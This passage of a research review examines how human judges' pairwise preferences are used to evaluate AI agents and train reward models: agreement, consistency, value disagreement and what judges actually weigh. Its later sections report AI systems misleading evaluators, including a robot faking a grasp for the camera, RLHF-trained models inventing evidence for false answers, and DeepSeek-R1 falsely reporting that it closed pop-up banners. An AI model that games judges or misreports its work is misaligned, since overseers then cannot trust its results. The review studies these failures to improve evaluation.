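For PADMÉ's 67.6%, p is (1 + √0.352) / 2, or about 80%. A majority of three is right if all three judges are right or exactly two are:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) ≈ 0.89

| Agreement between two judges | One judge is right | Majority of three is right | Majority of five is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 72% | 81% | 87% |
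| 67.6% | 80% | 89% | 94% |
| 80% | 89% | 96% | 99% |
| 90% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |

Under these assumptions, judges who disagree a third of the time can still produce quite accurate labels, but the assumptions are too generous, mainly because some pairs are harder than others for everyone. Suppose that the better agent is obvious in 35% of pairs, so every judge chooses it, and that everyone guesses in the other 65%. Two judges still agree on about 68% of pairs, but each judge is right only about 68% of the time. Taking the majority of three judges doesn't improve accuracy, because the majority of three guesses is no more likely to be right than a single guess.

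The agreement figures can't distinguish these two cases. In both, we would expect three judges to be unanimous on 51% of pairs, because pairwise agreement fixes the share of unanimous votes when there are three judges and two options. Confidence ratings give a little more information. If we apply the formula separately to the pairs where all of PADMÉ's judges were certain and to the rest, the estimate for the majority falls only from 89% to 88%. But confidence is an imperfect measure of difficulty, so the true figure may be a good deal lower.

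Judges can also make the same mistake. If 70% of people would choose the wrong agent in some pair, a majority of three judges will choose it 78% of the time. For example, DeepSeek-R1's false reports about pop-up banners could have misled everyone who relied on its logs. Adding judges would then have made the wrong answer look more certain.

The formula assumes too that all judges are equally good. If we keep the independence assumption but let accuracy vary, the agreement between judges i and j satisfies

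2A_ij − 1 = (2p_i − 1)(2p_j − 1)

Each panel in PADMÉ has three agreement figures and three unknown judge accuracies, so we can solve for the accuracies if we assume that judges make errors independently. The results range from 67% to 96%, and in both panels a majority vote would be less accurate than the best judge. These estimates are very rough, since they come from 75 pairs each and the independence assumption is doubtful. But they suggest that finding and keeping good judges may help as much as adding more judges.

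Whether to collect several votes per pair also depends on what the votes are for. Suppose a budget allows 450 votes to decide which of two closely matched agents is better. Under the table's assumptions, collecting one vote on each of 450 pairs provides about 70% more information than collecting three votes on each of 150, because judging more trajectories helps more than labelling each pair more accurately. A majority vote makes more sense when each label matters, as in a test set for automated judges, or when running the agents costs much more than judging them.

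### Does the same judge give the same answer twice?

Two judges may disagree because they have different standards or because one or both would answer differently a second time. Showing a judge the same comparison again helps to separate these causes.

If a judge would choose the left agent in 90% of viewings of a particular pair, two of that judge's answers will match 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. A second judge with the same tendencies would also agree with the first 82% of the time. But if the second judge would choose the right agent in 90% of viewings, the two would agree only 18% of the time, although each is still 82% consistent. On average, therefore, judges can't agree with each other more often than they agree with themselves, as long as they don't remember their earlier answers. The gap between those two rates reflects lasting differences between people.

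The best figures for agents are still the 79% and 89% from the two interfaces in the FARPLS test. Both may be a little high, because the repeats came in the same session and some people may have remembered the videos.

A longer delay seems to lower consistency, though the evidence comes from text. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers and judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Choices first marked "slightly better" changed so often that the researchers tested their models only on those marked "much better". The form let people answer "about the same", so some of the changes may have been from a slight preference to none.

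*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* reports high consistency when people rated the similarity of the same two texts again after a substantial delay, with the order reversed. Reversing the order is a good precaution because someone who always clicks "left" would otherwise look perfectly consistent. The study also included 32 pairs of identical texts, and people gave 31 of them the top similarity score. This shows that they were paying attention, but not that they could judge difficult pairs reliably.

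*RobotEQ 3.0* (Zhang, Che and colleagues, 2026) weights each judge's answers by how consistently that person judged repeated scenes. Ten people looked at 1,800 scenes and chose which of five possible actions a robot should take, selecting 2.24 on average. Twenty of the scenes appeared twice, without any sign that they were repeats. Each person's weight is the share of their 100 decisions about individual actions (20 scenes with five actions each) that stayed the same.

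This weighting treats differences between people as real preferences and penalises people only for changing their minds, which is sensible for a study of personal taste. But the weights aren't corrected for chance. Someone who picked actions at random, at the average rate of 2.24 out of five, would repeat about 51% of their decisions and get about half the weight of a perfectly consistent person. Subtracting chance agreement, as kappa does, would reduce that weight to almost zero.

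Some studies measure a judge's consistency without repeating any comparisons. *A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement* (2026) had five people compare pairs of texts, then built a ranking from each person's choices. Between 83% and 89% of the choices fitted the ranking of the person who made them. However, for each topic a person saw only 170 pairs drawn from 130 texts, so each text appeared fewer than three times on average. With so few comparisons per text, even random choices would fit the resulting ranking fairly well. The fit was significantly better than chance in 34 of 45 cases.

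Judges can also seem to contradict themselves when two questions measure different things. In 11% of the paired trials in *RoboArena*, the evaluator preferred a robot policy whose progress score was equal to or lower than the other's. Evaluators also cared about how the robot moved, so this mismatch shouldn't count as an error.

Nobody seems to have measured both how often judges agree with each other and how often they agree with themselves on the same pairs of agent trajectories. The study would be simple, but it would need many repeats. If a judge gives the same answer on 16 of 20 repeated pairs, the agreement rate is 80%, with a 95% interval of roughly 18 points either way. Twenty repeats are enough to detect a judge who is clicking at random, but too few to distinguish a fairly good judge from a very good one.

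## When judges disagree, is it error or a difference in values?

Two judges can each give the same answers every time and still disagree. The evaluator then has to decide whether one of them is wrong. If one judge missed a collision, the evaluator should correct the answer. But if one wants a fast robot and the other a careful one, both answers accurately reflect what the judges want, and overruling either would lose information.

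### Four sources of disagreement

| Source | Example | Same judge, same pair, later | What ends the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | A judge clicks the wrong button or overlooks a collision | The answer often changes | A second look |
| Missing information | The video doesn't show how hard a robot arm pressed, so judges assume different things | The answer usually stays the same | Showing the missing fact |
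| Unclear criterion | One judge takes "human-like" to mean like a person in real life, another like a person playing a game | The answer usually stays the same | A more precise question |
| Different wants | One judge values speed, another thoroughness | The answer stays the same | Nothing, even if both judges agree on the facts |

You can't tell from an agreement figure why judges disagree. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) lists vague instructions, too little training and a subjective task as possible causes of the same low figure. Causes of disagreement also interact. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of disagreement in text labelling, gives the example of ambiguous wording that different groups read differently.

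A judge who sees no real difference but has to choose will guess, and that guess can change when the judge repeats the comparison, just as a slip can. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who had called one text answer "much better" preferred the same answer three days later 73.9% of the time, compared with only 58.6% for "slightly better".

It is also hard to tell whether judges disagree because the criterion is unclear or because they want different things. Telling judges to choose the faster agent will probably make them agree more often, but a judge who cares about thoroughness will still care about it, and the data will no longer show that.

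### Why votes alone can't settle it

Suppose 70% of judges choose the left agent in some pair. At least three kinds of population would produce that result:

| What the judges are like | Two different judges agree | One judge gives the same answer twice |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers, choosing left 70% of the time | 58% | 58% |
| 70% always want left and 30% always want right | 58% | 100% |
| 40% always want left and 60% see no difference, so they guess | 58% | 70% |

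Agreement between judges is the same in every row, so collecting more votes from new people would not help tell the rows apart. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves more generally that anonymous left-or-right answers reveal the average preference, but that many combinations of lasting disagreement and hidden indifference fit the same answers.

Asking judges the same question twice measures how much of their disagreement is lasting. If left is scored as 1 and right as 0, the covariance between judges' first and second answers equals the variance, across judges, in the probability of choosing left. It is 0 when every judge has the same probability of choosing left, 0.21 when 70% always choose left and 30% always choose right, and 0.06 when 60% guess and the other 40% always choose left. This assumes that judges don't remember their first answer.

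A covariance of 0.06 could also come from people with mild but real leanings, so the form also needs an option to abstain. Saravanan and colleagues show that repeats and abstentions together are enough to recover all the quantities in their model, though they tested this only on artificial data.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) similarly concludes that, without information about who gave which answer, no method that minimises an average loss, as reward-model training does, can reliably estimate how much people's preferences vary. A dataset should therefore at least record which judge gave each answer, using a code number.

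### Two judges watching a car

The two best-documented cases for agents differ greatly. In the first, Kazantzidis and colleagues had a second judge go through all 600 pairs of driving clips for DROPJ, a method in which judges say whether each clip is safe before they give a preference.

| | Pairs with an unsafe clip | Other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Both judges answered and agreed | 287 | 75 |
| Both answered and disagreed | 6 | 22 |
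| Only one answered | 32 | 6 |
| Total | 325 | 103 |

When both judges answered, they disagreed on 2% of the pairs with an unsafe clip (6 of 293) and 23% of the others (22 of 97). These rates leave out 210 of the 600 pairs, because one judge skipped 38 and both skipped 172. Judges skipped pairs when the simulated video contained glitches or the case was too ambiguous, so many of the hard pairs are missing. Counting the 38 pairs that only one judge answered as disagreements raises the rates to 12% and 27%, which narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

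The researchers attribute all 22 disagreements on safe pairs to debatable cases. Debatable cases across the whole set included awkward zigzags and a car that passed close to the kerb on a turn. Some of the six disagreements about unsafe clips were oversights. This difference makes sense, because a judge can see whether a car is on the grass, but "better driving" doesn't specify how to weigh distance against smoothness. Two safe clips may also be closer in quality. The study doesn't report repeated answers or a trial with a more precise question, so we can't tell how many of the 22 disagreements reflect lasting differences in taste.

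One difference was clearly systematic. The second judge treated cars at the very edge of the road as mostly safe, while the first marked them unsafe or skipped them. The car that learned from the second judge stayed off the grass but approached the edge slightly more often. Random slips tend to cancel out over many pairs, but a consistent difference in standards can affect what the agent learns even if it causes few disagreements.

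### Two judges choosing a repair plan

Li and colleagues had two people judge each of 130 pairs of plans for repairing damage on a computer. The judges' kappa was 0.15, which corresponds to about 57% agreement if each side was chosen equally often. With so few pairs, the 95% interval for kappa runs from roughly −0.02 to 0.32, so the true agreement could be no better than chance.

The researchers argue that this low figure reflects "genuine normative diversity", not a flaw in the method. This is plausible, since people do have to weigh speed against thoroughness and users' choices. The researchers also made hard choices likely by instructing the language model that wrote the scenarios to avoid any situation with a single clear best fix, and the one that wrote the plans to make each new plan different from the earlier ones. They told the judges that there was no single correct answer.

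But judges also guess when two plans are about equally good. If all the judges had identical values and each recognised the better plan 69% of the time, their expected kappa would be 0.15. It would be the same if 69% of people firmly wanted one plan in every pair and 31% firmly wanted the other. The study doesn't report any repeated judgements, so we can't tell from its kappa whether judges disagreed because they were unsure or because their values differed.

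The judges' choices tended to follow their own ratings of speed and focus, which makes purely random clicking unlikely. But this pattern doesn't show that they would choose the same plan again. The judges were also a fairly similar group of Americans with degrees and programming skills, whose first language was English. A broader group might disagree more about values, but this sample can't show whether it would.

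The researchers could test their explanation with data they already have, because each judge rated both plans on eight dimensions. If two judges agree that plan A is faster and plan B more thorough but choose different plans, they are probably weighing speed and thoroughness differently. If they disagree about which plan is faster, they differ over the facts or the meaning of the scale. Having the same people judge 20 or 30 pairs again would show how stable their choices are.

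### Asking judges to look again

Studies of text and images show that such checks are practical. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), four people labelled how pairs of sentences were logically related, explained their labels and later reviewed the explanations. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.35 at first. It rose to 0.50 after they rejected some of their own labels, and to 0.69 after they also reviewed each other's.

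The first increase is good evidence of slips, since the people who made the labels withdrew them. The second is harder to interpret, because removing labels that other people reject will raise agreement even when the rejected label expresses a reasonable minority view.

*ToxiREX* (2026) asked annotators to classify their own disagreements about toxic comments. They had given identical answers for 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and identified different but equally right answers, agreement was at least 72% on every question. Most of the remaining disagreements were subjective, meaning each annotator accepted the other's answer as a valid reading.

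Asking the same people again after a delay gives a measure of how stable their judgements are. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), six people relabelled some of the same images after five months. Their new scores correlated at 0.788 with their old ones, significantly higher than the correlation between different people. Some of the variation therefore came from lasting differences between people, and some came from the same person scoring an image differently at different times.

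Judges may also lack a stable preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined how individuals scored chatbot answers to similar requests. In one dataset, the typical person gave scores at least 15 points apart in more than half of these cases. Some of the differences may have been justified, since the requests were not identical. Still, a minority vote may not reflect a firmly held value.

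### Stating the context first

Much disagreement about text answers may come from missing context. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) noted in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* that people agree on only about 65% of pairwise choices in some datasets. They proposed specifying the context before asking which answer is better. For example, the better explanation of why the sky is blue depends on whether it is meant for a five-year-old or for a reader who wants a scientific account.

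One dataset contains more than 20,000 examples in which changing the context, such as the criterion for judging, reverses which response is preferred. In one example, the request is for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One essay is preferred if the criterion is nutritional and historical facts, and the other if it is the effect on the food industry. A reward model matched the intended choice 51% of the time without the criterion and 87% with it. Further training on such examples raised the 87% to 98.5%.

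This shows that context can determine the right answer, but not how much adding context would reduce human disagreement. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the examples so that the preference would reverse, and the results table covers models, not people. An instruction can also be too specific. If it named the winner, everyone would agree without judging anything.

The idea is easy to apply to agents. In a simple experiment, judges would compare videos of two household robots, and half of them would first read that a child is asleep in the next room. If the judges with this context agreed more often than the others, missing context had probably caused some of the disagreement. If they still disagreed, but each gave the same answer when asked again, the more likely cause would be that they want different things.

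### Matters of taste

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined disagreements in two large sets of comparisons between chatbot answers. People's preferences diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, even after the researchers excluded cases with only ties or slight preferences. Three of the researchers then assigned causes to a sample of 50 pairs from each set. A pair could have several causes, and these were among the most common:

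| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| A request with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% |

The researchers conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences, not from mistakes by the judges. People can clearly differ over length and format. However, the researchers inferred these causes from the answers without asking the judges again, so a disagreement about a long answer and a short one may have a cause other than length. The researchers also agreed only moderately with each other on the causes, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58.

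### Differences between people and groups

No study seems to have measured whether people of different ages, countries or professions prefer different agent trajectories. Such a study would have to compare agreement within groups with agreement between them. Suppose 80% of engineers prefer the left agent in a pair, but only 40% of customers do. Two engineers would then agree 68% of the time, two customers 52%, and an engineer and a customer 44%. Average agreement within groups (60%) is 16 points higher than agreement between them, which is the square of the difference between 0.8 and 0.4.

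Small panels can differ by chance, as PADMÉ's two similar panels did. An analyst can check for this by shuffling the group labels many times and seeing how often an equally large gap appears.

The closest available evidence comes from a study of people choosing robot actions. For *RobotEQ 3.0*, Zhang and colleagues gave 20 people a questionnaire about personality, trust in robots and other traits, then kept the ten whose answers differed most. This selection makes individual differences easier to see but exaggerates how much ordinary people vary. People with similar trust in robots tended to choose similar actions, while people with similar levels of extraversion tended to choose different ones. These results are based on 45 pairs drawn from only ten people, so one unusual person could affect nine pairs.

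The researchers also found that models predicted a person's choices better when they had that person's profile. But the main results use whichever profile setting worked best for each person and model. For one participant, a model's score rose from 69.6 to between 78.2 and 80.4 when it was given any single trait, whether extraversion, empathy or trust in robots. If the personal details mattered, we would expect some traits to help much more than others. Adding any profile may have changed how the model answered, regardless of what the profile said. Giving the model somebody else's profile would test this.

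### What to do with a split

In adjudication, a third person or the judges together decide the answer. This is the right remedy for slips and missing facts, because someone can replay the video and check. But when the judges want different things, adjudication just replaces their values with the adjudicator's. Software that asks judges to reconsider carries a similar risk. The check Kazantzidis and colleagues tried flags debatable answers as well as obvious mistakes, so repeated prompts could push a new judge towards the standard of whoever supplied the earlier answers.

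A majority vote is cheaper and removes many independent errors, but it also hides minority preferences. If 60% of people want a fast agent and 40% want a thorough one, the majority label favours the fast agent every time, so the labels used to train the reward model don't reflect what the 40% want.

Keeping every vote preserves the 60–40 split, so the best-fitting gap in predicted reward is ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.4, instead of growing without limit. But an agent that simply maximises reward will still choose speed every time. The distribution is useful only if the developer acts on it, such as by having the agent ask the user which they prefer.

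Training an ordinary reward model on every vote doesn't reliably reveal which pairs are divisive either. Zhang, Wang and colleagues measured how often a model rated a divisive pair as more divisive than a pair on which people agreed. Ordinary models did so 40% to 49% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Models that predicted a range of opinions about each answer did so 55% to 65% of the time, but still missed many disagreements. The best of these on MultiPref predicted individual choices as well as the ordinary models did. The training data also needs several votes per pair, so the same budget covers fewer pairs.

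Using a separate model for each person does the most to respect their differences. Pitis and colleagues found that 16 to 32 choices could be enough to infer a useful user profile for text answers. Each person has to supply those choices, however, and the model may learn their errors as preferences. The developer also has to keep records of each person's preferences.

Several methods try to share data between people:

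- *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) learns a common set of directions in which preferences can vary, then adapts the agent to individual users.
- *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) learns a set of representative reward models from diverse users.
- *PrefMoE* (2026) combines several specialised reward models to handle conflicting labels.

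Sharing data reduces the burden on each person, but someone with unusual preferences may still get a model that fits badly. The robotics study used scripted users who weighed a few qualities in fixed proportions, with some random mistakes added. Real people may change their minds or care about qualities the study left out.

### The case for one standard

Personal models are least suitable when an agent's behaviour affects other people. A passenger may enjoy taking corners fast, but that preference shouldn't decide how much danger a pedestrian faces. A shared standard also lets an inspector check every car against the same rule. Dangerous events are rare, so one person's answers may contain too few examples to train a model on.

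DROPJ offers some support for this view. Its two judges rarely disagreed about unsafe clips when both answered, so a common standard for safety seems achievable. A common standard also matters more for safety than for other judgements, because wrong safety answers harmed training the most.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues discuss a strict policy under which a chatbot refuses a request if anyone thinks that complying is unsafe. An evaluator could similarly mark a trajectory unsafe if any judge objects. Suppose each of four judges misses a real danger 20% of the time and wrongly flags a safe trajectory 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, all four miss a danger only 0.16% of the time, but at least one flags a safe trajectory 19% of the time. That many false alarms is reasonable when an accident would be serious, but not when the worst result is a clumsy turn.

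Someone still has to choose the standard, and the judges' disagreement about the edge of the road shows how specific it must be. A rule could say that one wheel on the kerb counts as unsafe. A rule for repairing harm would be much harder to agree on, because people may reasonably differ on whether an agent should stop the damage immediately or consult the user first. The best compromise is probably to set common rules for dangers that a judge can see and check, and to separately record people's preferences among the trajectories that pass. DROPJ's form already has this structure.

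## Do judges prefer the behaviour that is better?

Judges who apply the same rule can still agree and be wrong, because they can overlook the same danger. *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026) gives an example from text labelling, not agents. An expert compared labels from people and from language models without knowing which were which. The expert preferred the human labels in 51.5% of 515 decisive comparisons, effectively a draw. But the expert preferred the model labels in some categories where people had agreed closely with each other, and strongly preferred the human labels in others where agreement was low.

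Judges can miss what happened when an agent acts, or answer a different question from the one the analyst had in mind. The second problem is easiest to see with short clips.

### What people weigh in a clip

Reward models usually assume that a judge prefers the clip in which the agent collects more reward. Researchers call this total the partial return, because a clip covers only part of an attempt. Christiano and colleagues relied on this assumption. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people instead judge how good the agent's decisions were. Their measure is regret, the amount that those decisions cost compared with perfect play from the same starting point:

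regret = V(start) − [partial return + V(end)]

V is the most that the agent could still earn from a given position.

In a simple game, a van earns 50 points for reaching its destination and 1 for collecting a coin, and loses 1 for every move. Two vans start ten moves from the destination, so the most either can earn is 50 − 10 = 40. Van A drives three squares away from the destination and collects a coin on the third, while Van B drives three squares towards the destination.

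| | Van A | Van B |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −3 + 1 = −2 | −3 |
| Most it can still earn | 50 − 13 = 37 | 50 − 7 = 43 |
| Regret | 40 − (−2 + 37) = 5 | 40 − (−3 + 43) = 0 |

Partial return favours van A by one point, which gives it a 73% chance of being chosen under the Bradley-Terry formula. Regret favours van B by five points, which gives it a 99% chance. Knox and colleagues describe a case in which one car speeds towards a brick wall and another scrapes the wall while escaping a crash. If the first car's clip ends before the impact, only the second car has lost any points, so partial return favours the car that is about to crash.

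The two accounts give the same answer if both attempts start from the same position, both run to the end, and chance plays no part. The difference between them therefore matters less for BEDD's judges, who could see how each attempt ended, than for judges of short clips.

The accounts also differ when chance affects the result, even for complete attempts. Suppose a lottery ticket costs 1 and has one chance in a thousand of winning 100. The ticket is worth 0.10 on average, so buying it has a regret of 0.90 whether it wins or not. But the partial return of a winning ticket is 99. Like the lottery winner, an agent that deletes a folder without checking it and happens to delete only junk was lucky, and a judge who looks only at the result will see nothing wrong.

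To find out which account fits people better, Knox and colleagues taught Mechanical Turk workers a delivery game like the one above, with points described as dollars. Fifty workers who had understood the game then made 1,812 choices between short clips. Regret predicted the choices better, with an average loss of 0.57 against 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for a coin toss. The regret model typically gave the choice a person made a probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for partial return. The advantage is small, and neither account predicts individual choices well. Regret also assumes that judges can recognise the best decision, which is doubtful when they don't know the task.

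### How the wrong account distorts a reward model

Suppose judges choose by regret but the software models their choices using partial return. To fit the preference for van B, the software has to assign B's moves a higher reward than A's, although an ordinary move incurs the same penalty in either direction. The learned reward is actually a score for each decision, with zero for the best available move and a negative number for any other.

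*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) proved that an agent trained on exact scores of this kind still learns the best behaviour. The scores also make learning easier, because each one shows immediately whether a move was right. This may explain why the standard method works so well despite its doubtful assumption.

In practice, the scores contain errors. If these errors make a round trip worth 0.1 points when it should be worth less than zero, the agent can earn more by circling forever than by delivering the parcel. The 2023 paper suggests a simpler approach that avoids this problem. The agent picks the highest-scoring move in each position and does not treat the scores as rewards to accumulate.

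Partial return can cause problems even when judges follow it perfectly. If the software adds 2 to the reward for every move, the totals for two three-move clips both rise by 6, and the difference between them stays the same. The software therefore can't learn from comparing such clips whether each move should lose or earn 1 point. If moves lose points, the van hurries to its destination, but if they earn points, it stays on the road as long as possible. Pairs in which one clip ends early help, because the added amounts no longer cancel.

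### Changing how judges choose

Researchers can deal with a mismatch by changing the software's assumption or by changing how people choose. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried the second approach with the delivery game. Everyone first learned how the game awards points. The researchers then tested three ways of moving people towards partial return or regret:

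- **Extra information:** 39 people saw each clip's partial return, 43 saw its regret and 42 saw neither. Nobody told them to use these figures.
- **Training:** Ten people learned to calculate partial return and choose by it, ten did the same for regret, and ten had no such lesson. In a second version with new groups of ten, people had the lesson in the delivery game but then judged clips of a spaceship game with different scoring.
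- **Question wording:** Nine people answered "Which path do you prefer?", nine answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and nine answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The table shows how often people's choices matched each account, first in the group that had no special treatment and then in the group that the researchers tried to influence:

| Method | Partial return, untreated | Partial return, influenced | Regret, untreated | Regret, influenced |
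|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra information | 48.6% | 75.3% | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training, same game | 53.7% | 75.5% | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, new game | 60.0% | 86.3% | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Question wording | 54.8% | 65.2% | 69.9% | 68.7% |

The untreated groups always matched regret more often than partial return, which supports the 2022 result. Showing people the figures had a large effect in both directions, but it requires knowing the true reward, and an evaluator who knew that would have little need for judges. Training is more practical, but its effect carried over to the new game only for partial return, not for regret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, because people trained on regret found it harder to stay focused, but these people also had less room to improve.

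Changing one question takes almost no effort, and it moved people about ten points towards partial return. Asking about decision-making made no clear difference, perhaps because people already think about decisions when asked which path they prefer. Wording can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider where the van ended up as well as what it earned. By one measure, the question instead moved people significantly towards regret, which ignores lucky outcomes.

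The results for wording are less certain than the number of answers suggests, because only nine people gave the 437 answers about immediate outcomes. If answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the 437 answers carry only about as much information as 76 independent ones, and the ten-point difference could easily come from who was in each group. The researchers also removed many people who misunderstood the game or weren't paying attention, including 33 of 60 in the wording experiment. In the first training experiment, they removed nine of 19 people from both the untreated and partial-return groups but only one of 11 from the regret group, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than their training.

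Most of the methods also produced better reward models, meaning that an agent following the learned reward came close to the best possible score more often. The main exception was training on partial return in the same game, where people's choices fitted the formula much better but the resulting agents did comparatively poorly. The researchers attribute this to the problem of added constants, so making people's answers fit a formula is not enough if the formula leaves part of the reward undetermined.

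Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues stress that they want to change how people express their goals, not the goals themselves. But people trained on partial return didn't fully accept the rule, rating their agreement with it at 4.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 6.3 for those trained on regret. Judging by a rule they don't fully accept does no harm if the reward model assumes the same rule. Otherwise, the model will learn the rule as though it were what people wanted. Researchers should therefore specify on the form whether judges should compare results or decisions, and build the same assumption into the reward model.

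### Behaviour that only looks good

Even a clear question doesn't help if judges can't see what happened. *Learning from human preferences*, OpenAI's 2017 description of work by Christiano and colleagues, gives a well-known example. A simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to hold its hand in front of the object, which looked like a grasp from the camera's position. Judges watching from that camera could all have agreed, wrongly, that the robot had succeeded. The researchers dealt with this by adding thick white lines to the picture as visual cues.

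The robot did not have to intend to deceive anyone, because training rewards whatever judges approve of and so can increase hidden failures along with real successes. Suppose an agent succeeds in 50% of its attempts, fails visibly in 40% and fails in a way that looks like success in 10%. Judges approve 60% of the attempts, and one in six of those approvals is wrong. After training, the agent might succeed in 55% of its attempts, fail visibly in 10% and fail in a way that looks like success in 35%. Judges now approve 90% of the attempts, but real success has risen by only five percentage points, and nearly two in five approvals are wrong.

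*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found this pattern in text answers and short programs. People judged one answer at a time instead of comparing pairs, and the study did not test agents. In the first task, a model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer. Thirty-five people had three minutes each to decide whether the answer was right. The researchers compared the model before and after training on a reward model that imitated human judgements. They used two such reward models, one based on judgements of this kind of answer and the other on general votes from Chatbot Arena.

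| Source of the reward | Increase in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |

The answers were hardly more correct after training, and people became more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. The trained model had learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence and to make consistent arguments for false conclusions.

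In the second task, ten students had ten minutes to check a program and could run it on their own test cases. Approval rose by 14.3 points after the model's training, again with little improvement in correctness, and the students accepted wrong programs 18.3 points more often. Some programs passed every test the students wrote but still contained errors. The training also made the programs harder to read.

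However, the training behind the programming result used no human approval. In a pilot study, people had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests available. This reward imitated human checking quite well. Its correlation with people's verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between two people. The students' verdicts correlated less with actual correctness (0.49) than with each other, partly because the students were running the same kind of easy test.

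These were small models by current standards, and people had little time to check their output. A more capable model might make fewer mistakes, but they might also be harder to find. No comparable experiment seems to exist for agents, though DeepSeek-R1 misled BrowserArena's users by wrongly reporting that it had closed pop-up banners. No one seems to have tested whether a polished final report makes judges favour an agent whose work failed. A simple test would be to show two groups of judges the same pairs of trajectories, but include the agents' final reports for only one group.

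### Length, style and visual finish

Chi and colleagues point out that a website can look better than its rival but be broken. A vote between two websites combines looks and function in one answer, and a reward model may learn to favour something else. Chi and colleagues describe a known bias in reward models that read only code, which tend to favour longer programs. They trained one reward model on people's votes and the websites' code, and another on the votes and recordings of an automated user trying the websites. They then used each to train a coding agent, with an added penalty for websites that failed to build or display.

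The agent trained with the recordings wrote 35.7% less code than the other agent, and its websites built successfully 88.5% of the time, against 81.3%. Both agents were trained using the same votes, so the voters' taste for long or elaborate websites can't explain this difference. The other agent's reward model saw only code, and length was probably an easy feature for it to use. Researchers should therefore check what information the reward model received before blaming judges for a trained agent's bias.

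Little research has measured whether human judges favour agents that produce more work, or work that looks more polished. It is also hard to say when such a preference is a mistake. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026), automated judges gave more weight than developers to whether suggested code worked, and less to whether it was explicit and clear. When developers asked for edits to existing code, they valued clearer structure and readability. People who have to maintain a program have good reason to care about these qualities, even if they don't affect its test results.

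But people may also prefer something that will cause them problems later. The programmers in *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) preferred a coding agent to a chatbot and found it more helpful and easier to use, although they recognised that they understood their code less well. Their preference makes sense if they only want to finish the task. But if they will have to repair the program next month, a vote taken today leaves out the added difficulty of repairing code they understand less well.

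### Comparing preferences with task success

People judging code care about more than whether it passes tests. *SWE-IF* (2025) compared 31 language models and found that combining how well the code worked with how well it followed instructions, including instructions about things other than function, predicted human preference substantially better than either did alone. If a user asks for a small change and the agent rewrites the whole file, the program may pass its tests but still disappoint the user.

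*RoboArena* provides the most detailed comparison for robots. After each of the 612 paired trials, evaluators also ran the other five robot policies on the same task and scored their progress, which gave 4,284 scored attempts in total. The researchers treated the ranking by average score as correct. Rankings based on preferences alone matched it better than a conventional test did. They were already quite accurate after 100 comparisons and improved with more.

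This is good evidence that people's preferences reflect task progress, but the comparison isn't fully independent. The same evaluators who chose between two robots also scored them, so if an evaluator wrongly thought a robot had closed a drawer, both measures could contain the error. A sensor on the drawer would be a better check. The preferences also came from the same tasks as the correct ranking, while the conventional test used 17 separate tasks.

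People can also catch faults that automatic checks miss. Chi and colleagues collected complaints from users who were building games with coding agents, such as a character falling through platforms. They turned each complaint into a requirement, such as being able to stand on a platform, and a person then checked that the game failed to meet it. An automated judge that read the code detected only 63.0% of these broken features, although it had a list of exactly what to check. When it could also play the game, it detected 71.1%.

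Users therefore noticed many problems that were hard to find by reading code. However, the comparison favours users because the broken features came from their complaints, so the data left out faults that no user noticed, such as a security hole. A fair test would need faults found in some other way, including ones that are invisible during normal play.

### Reducing these errors

Judges need to see evidence of success that doesn't depend on the agent's own account. For a robot, this might be a second camera angle that shows whether the hand is touching the object. For an agent that issues refunds, it could be the payment record instead of the message telling the customer the money is on its way. The evidence should also be hard for the agent to change, or training may teach the agent to change it.

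Letting judges try what an agent has built helps, but it isn't enough. The students in Wen and colleagues' study could run the programs and still accepted many wrong ones. Judges also need time and difficult test cases, such as very large numbers for a calculator or two keys pressed at once in a game. Someone other than the agent's developer should write these cases, and they should change from time to time so that an agent can't learn to pass only those.

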